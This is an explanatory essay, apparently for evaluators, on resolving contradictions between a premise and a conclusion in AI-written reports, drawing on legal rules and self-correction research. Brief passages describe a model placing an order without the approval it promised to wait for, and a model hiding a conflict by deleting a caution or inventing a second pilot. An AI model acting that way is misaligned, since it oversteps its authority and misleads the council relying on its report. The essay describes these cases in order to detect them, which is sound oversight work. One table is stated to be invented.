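American courts have a similar rule for juries. A judge may ask a jury for written answers to specific questions as well as a general verdict. For example, a jury might answer that a driver was neither speeding nor careless, but still find the driver liable to an injured cyclist. Under the U.S. Court of International Trade's *Rule 49. Special Verdict; General Verdict and Questions*, the judge may then enter judgment according to the answers, have the jury reconsider, or order a new trial. The judge may not follow the verdict over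 the answers. If the answers also conflict with each other, the judge must not enter judgment. The rule for federal civil cases in the US Code (2010) has the same wording.

Both approaches would stop the council from acting on the pilot report's recommendation merely because it is the operative conclusion. But unlike a court, which can annul a judgment or recall a jury, a reader may have nobody to send a report back to.

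### Four positions on which statement governs

The conclusion should arguably govern because readers act on it and because the model wrote it with the whole analysis in its input. The model may have written the opening before it had examined any data. But mistakes in the analysis also carry forward to the conclusion, so the later statement isn't necessarily better informed.

The argument for letting the premise govern is that a limit set in advance is harder to adjust to fit a preferred answer. For this reason, medical researchers often publish their analysis plan before a trial. Some benchmarks also assume that the earlier statement is right. In ConStory-Bench, Li and colleagues treat earlier text as the truth "by design" and judge later text against it. The generator in *RankJudge* keeps the earlier turn accurate and inserts the flaw in the later one.

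That assumption is reasonable for a story, where a character has blue eyes because the writer said so, and for a test in which the evaluator planted the error. But an ordinary report can state something false on its first page, and a detector's score on these benchmarks doesn't show whether it would recognise a mistaken premise.

A third position lets the later statement govern if the model says it is revising the earlier one. The reader then knows which instruction to follow, though the evaluator still has to check whether the revision is justified. The model also has to say which statement holds. The judge in *AbductionBench* accepts a contradiction that the model merely acknowledges, so it would pass a report that ended with "This recommendation conflicts with the caution on page one", even though the council still wouldn't know what to do.

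The fourth position is that neither statement governs, and the evaluator returns the output for correction. This is the best general rule for unannounced contradictions, because the evaluator can't tell from the conflict alone which statement is wrong.

Readers may still need a default when there is no time to correct the report, for example if the council votes tonight. Ignoring any recommendation that breaks the report's own limit is as simple and predictable as following it. The council would then be in the same position as before it asked, and the usual drawback is a delay.

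Delay can be the riskier choice. Suppose a report opens with "The river has too few sensors to support a forecast" and ends with "Evacuate the lower town tonight, because the sensors show a two-metre rise." Ignoring the warning could lead to deaths, while an unnecessary evacuation would displace residents for one night. When there is no time to check, the reader should compare the harm from each possible mistake.

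### A procedure for each type of premise

With time to check, an evaluator can work through these steps:

1. Confirm that the statements conflict under the same conditions. If the report announces a revision, treat the later statement as its instruction and check the reason given for the change.
2. Identify the type of premise, and check both statements against the evidence listed in the table.
3. Mark whichever statement fails the check. If both fail, mark both. If nothing settles the matter, mark the pair as unresolved.
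4. Have the model or a person correct the error, along with every passage that depends on it.

| Type of premise | Example | What settles the conflict | Default until then |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope limit | "A 40-person pilot cannot support any estimate of effect." | The study's design and size | Stay within the limit. |
| Definition | "Costs" means staff overtime. | The data behind each figure | Use the defined meaning, and recalculate figures that depart from it. |
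| Factual assumption | Federal funding continues. | Records or an up-to-date source | Make the conclusion conditional on the assumption. |
| Assessment of evidence | The survey is "weak evidence". | The evidence itself | Use the less confident assessment. |
| Commitment on conduct | "I will not place an order without the council's approval." | Permission from someone with authority | Stop the action. |

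A changed definition can reverse a decision. Suppose the department spends $2 million a year on overtime out of a total budget of $20 million, and the programme costs $1 million a year. An 18% cut in overtime saves $360,000, so the city loses $640,000. An 18% cut in the whole budget saves $3.6 million, so the city gains $2.6 million. The evaluator has to find out whether the model calculated the 18% from overtime or from the whole budget, because the definition on page two might not match the data.

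A commitment about conduct differs from a factual claim because evidence can't prove it false. If the model promises to wait for approval and then orders the supplier's software without it, the model has broken its promise even if the software is excellent. But the promise itself could be the mistake if the council had instructed the model to place the order immediately.

### Three worked cases

Suppose the pilot's records show that costs fell by an average of 18% per person across 40 people, with a standard deviation of 60 percentage points in individual changes. The standard error is 60 ÷ √40, or about 9.5 points, so the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of about 37% to a rise of about 1%. The pilot also had no comparison group. The stated limit is therefore right, so the evaluator marks the recommendation as the error, and the corrected report proposes a larger trial.

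A statistician might object that 40 people can support an imprecise estimate. The caution would be more accurate as "cannot support a reliable estimate", but the recommendation would still be unsupported.

**The premise is the mistake.** Suppose the city's file describes a pilot in 40 buildings with 3,100 residents, and the model wrote "40-person" by mistake. The city chose the buildings at random and compared them with 40 similar ones. Its analysts accounted for similarities between neighbours and found a saving of 18%, with an interval from 11% to 25%.

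The recommendation now has good support, and the evaluator marks the caution. Following the caution would have led the city to pay for another trial it might not need. The *Dawes* rules happen to give the right instruction here, but they would have given the same one for 40 people.

**Neither statement has enough support.** The supplier's software is described as "too unreliable for daily use" in section 3 of the report and "a dependable choice" in section 9. According to the sources, version 2 crashed on 6 of 20 test days, and the supplier says version 3 fixed the problem. No one independent of the supplier has tested version 3. The evaluator marks the pair as unresolved and returns the report, and the council asks for a test of version 3 before buying it.

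### Checking the sources

The three cases depended on documents outside the report. For each statement, the evaluator should find the original record and check the number, the conditions and the date. If both statements cite the same record, reading it once may settle the conflict.

*PICON*, by Kim and colleagues, measures *retest consistency* separately from internal and external consistency. Retest consistency is whether a chatbot gives the same answer when an interviewer repeats a question. The interviewer asks ten opening questions, then 40 others, then the first ten again. In one example, a chatbot first said it had two children and later said it had none. Repeating the question shows that the answer is unstable, but only outside evidence could show which answer fits the person the chatbot is playing.

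### Regenerating the conclusion

An evaluator with access to the original model can delete the conclusion and have the model regenerate it several times to see whether the recommendation was a one-off slip. Changing what the model reads first can also show where the premise stopped having an effect. The results below are invented.

| Text given to the model | New conclusions that recommend citywide adoption |
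|---|---|
| The whole report up to the last page | 16 of 20 |
| The caution and the pilot's data only | 2 of 20 |
| The whole report, with the caution deleted | 17 of 20 |

The model usually follows the caution when it is given only the caution and the data. Deleting the caution from the full report makes almost no difference. Something in the middle sections is probably responsible, such as a passage that treats the 18% as established, so the evaluator should look there.

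Some evidence suggests that correct answers survive this kind of test more often than wrong ones. In *Reliable Chain-of-Thought via Prefix Consistency*, Iwase, Ichihara and colleagues (2026) cut reasoning traces after three quarters of their length and had the models write the rest again. Across five models and four sets of maths and science problems, correct answers always recurred more often on average than wrong ones. On olympiad-level science questions, GPT-OSS-120B repeated correct answers 66.0% of the time and wrong ones 22.3%. The smaller Nemotron2-9B repeated correct answers 45.0% of the time and wrong ones 37.5%.

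Suppose a third of a model's original answers are correct. With the first pair of rates, an answer that comes back has about a 60% chance of being correct:

(⅓ × 0.660) ÷ (⅓ × 0.660 + ⅔ × 0.223) = 0.60

With the second pair, the chance is about 38%, barely above the original one-third. The problems in the study also had definite answers, whereas a report can reasonably make any of several recommendations.

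A stable answer can still be wrong. *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning* (2026) measures stability as the share of continuations from a partial trace that reach the original answer. It found that correct answers were not always more stable than wrong ones, because models sometimes settled on a wrong answer very early.

The evaluator can test the premise in a similar way. *Thought Branches* (2025) describes a *resilience score* for sentences in a reasoning trace. A program has the model rewrite the trace from a given sentence onwards, then finds the new sentence closest in meaning to the original. If the match is close enough, the program repeats the process from there. The score is the number of rounds before the idea disappears. A high score for the caution would suggest that it wasn't a passing remark, though not that it was correct.

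### Asking the model to reconcile the statements

Two statements may seem to conflict only because the report left something out. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2026), in *Explanation Generation for Contradiction Reconciliation with LLMs*, give the example of Cassie, who hates coffee but buys it every day. The statements are compatible if she buys it for her coworkers.

They asked 13 models to explain away 195 apparent contradictions between short texts. An explanation succeeded if it met two conditions, as judged by another model:

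- The first statement and the explanation together entail the second statement.
- The explanation doesn't contradict the first statement.

The best model, gpt-5.6-sol, succeeded 62.6% of the time with thinking and 62.1% without it. Outputs twice as long had 44% lower odds of success, even after the researchers controlled for the model and for how many people had called the pair a contradiction. When two human annotators agreed, the judge matched their verdict 82% of the time.

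An explanation can pass this test and still be false. A model could reconcile the pilot report by writing, "The caution refers to a first pilot, and the 18% comes from a second pilot with 2,000 residents." That explanation could meet both conditions even if no second pilot took place. Chan and colleagues expect users to validate such explanations before relying on them.

The evaluator should ask the model to quote a passage from the report or its sources that removes the conflict, and let it answer "no such passage". A genuine quotation may reveal a condition that the detector missed. If the model offers an explanation without a genuine quotation, the evaluator should treat it only as a suggestion about what to check next.

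A model's account of why it made a mistake calls for the same caution. *Which Answer Did the Seventeen-Year-Old Write?* (2026) reports that six frontier models' explanations of their own errors did not always match the accuracy and confidence the models showed in separate sessions.

### Whether models can correct the conflict themselves

A model's second attempt can introduce errors as well as remove them. In *When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?*, Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues (2026) had five models revise their answers without outside feedback. The table shows results for two of the models on logic puzzles, in which they had to find true-or-false values that satisfied a formula, and on the multiple-choice part of BBEH, a collection of difficult reasoning questions.

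| Model and task | Correct before | Correct after | Changed from wrong to right | Changed from right to wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5, logic puzzles | 75.6% | 93.6% | 17.9% | 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5, BBEH | 35.0% | 34.5% | 12.8% | 13.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, logic puzzles | 60.7% | 82.9% | 22.6% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, BBEH | 42.0% | 47.8% | 15.5% | 9.8% |

A proposed solution to a logic puzzle is easy to check against the formula, which may explain why the models rarely made a correct one wrong. Gains within BBEH were also larger on question types that other models had rated easier to verify.

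Checking the recommendation against an explicit caution is somewhat like checking a puzzle solution, because the model can check whether the reason for adoption relies on the pilot. Deciding whether a survey is weak evidence is less like checking a puzzle solution. Stav and colleagues didn't test long-form writing, so the gains may not be the same size for reports.

Models also overlook mistakes in their own text that they would correct in someone else's, which *Self-Correction Bench* (2025) calls the self-correction blind spot. According to *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026), the blind-spot rate averaged 64.5% across 14 open models, and adding the word "Wait" after the error reduced it by 89.3%. *Self-Correction Bench* also found a rate of 41.4% for Claude Sonnet 4. These models are no longer the strongest available, but starting a new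 conversation and presenting the report as another writer's work is an easy precaution.

Noticing an error and repairing it are separate abilities. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) tested three models on arithmetic word problems. Claude detected only 10% of its errors but corrected 29% when asked to try again. All three models got worse at correcting an error when they were told where it was. GPT-3.5 corrected 26.8% of its errors and DeepSeek, which was more accurate, corrected only 16.7%, but DeepSeek's figure represents about five corrections out of about 30 errors.

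Outside information makes correction more dependable. *Can LLMs Correct Themselves?* (2025) reports significant gains from self-correction both with and without external sources, but the gains were steadier with them. For the pilot report, the evaluator should give the model the pilot's records along with the two conflicting statements.

The evaluator also has to check that the model didn't remove the contradiction just by deleting the caution. The instruction should require the model to name the statement it corrected, quote the evidence for the change, and keep any limit the evidence still supports. A program can then compare the two versions and show a person every premise the model deleted or weakened.
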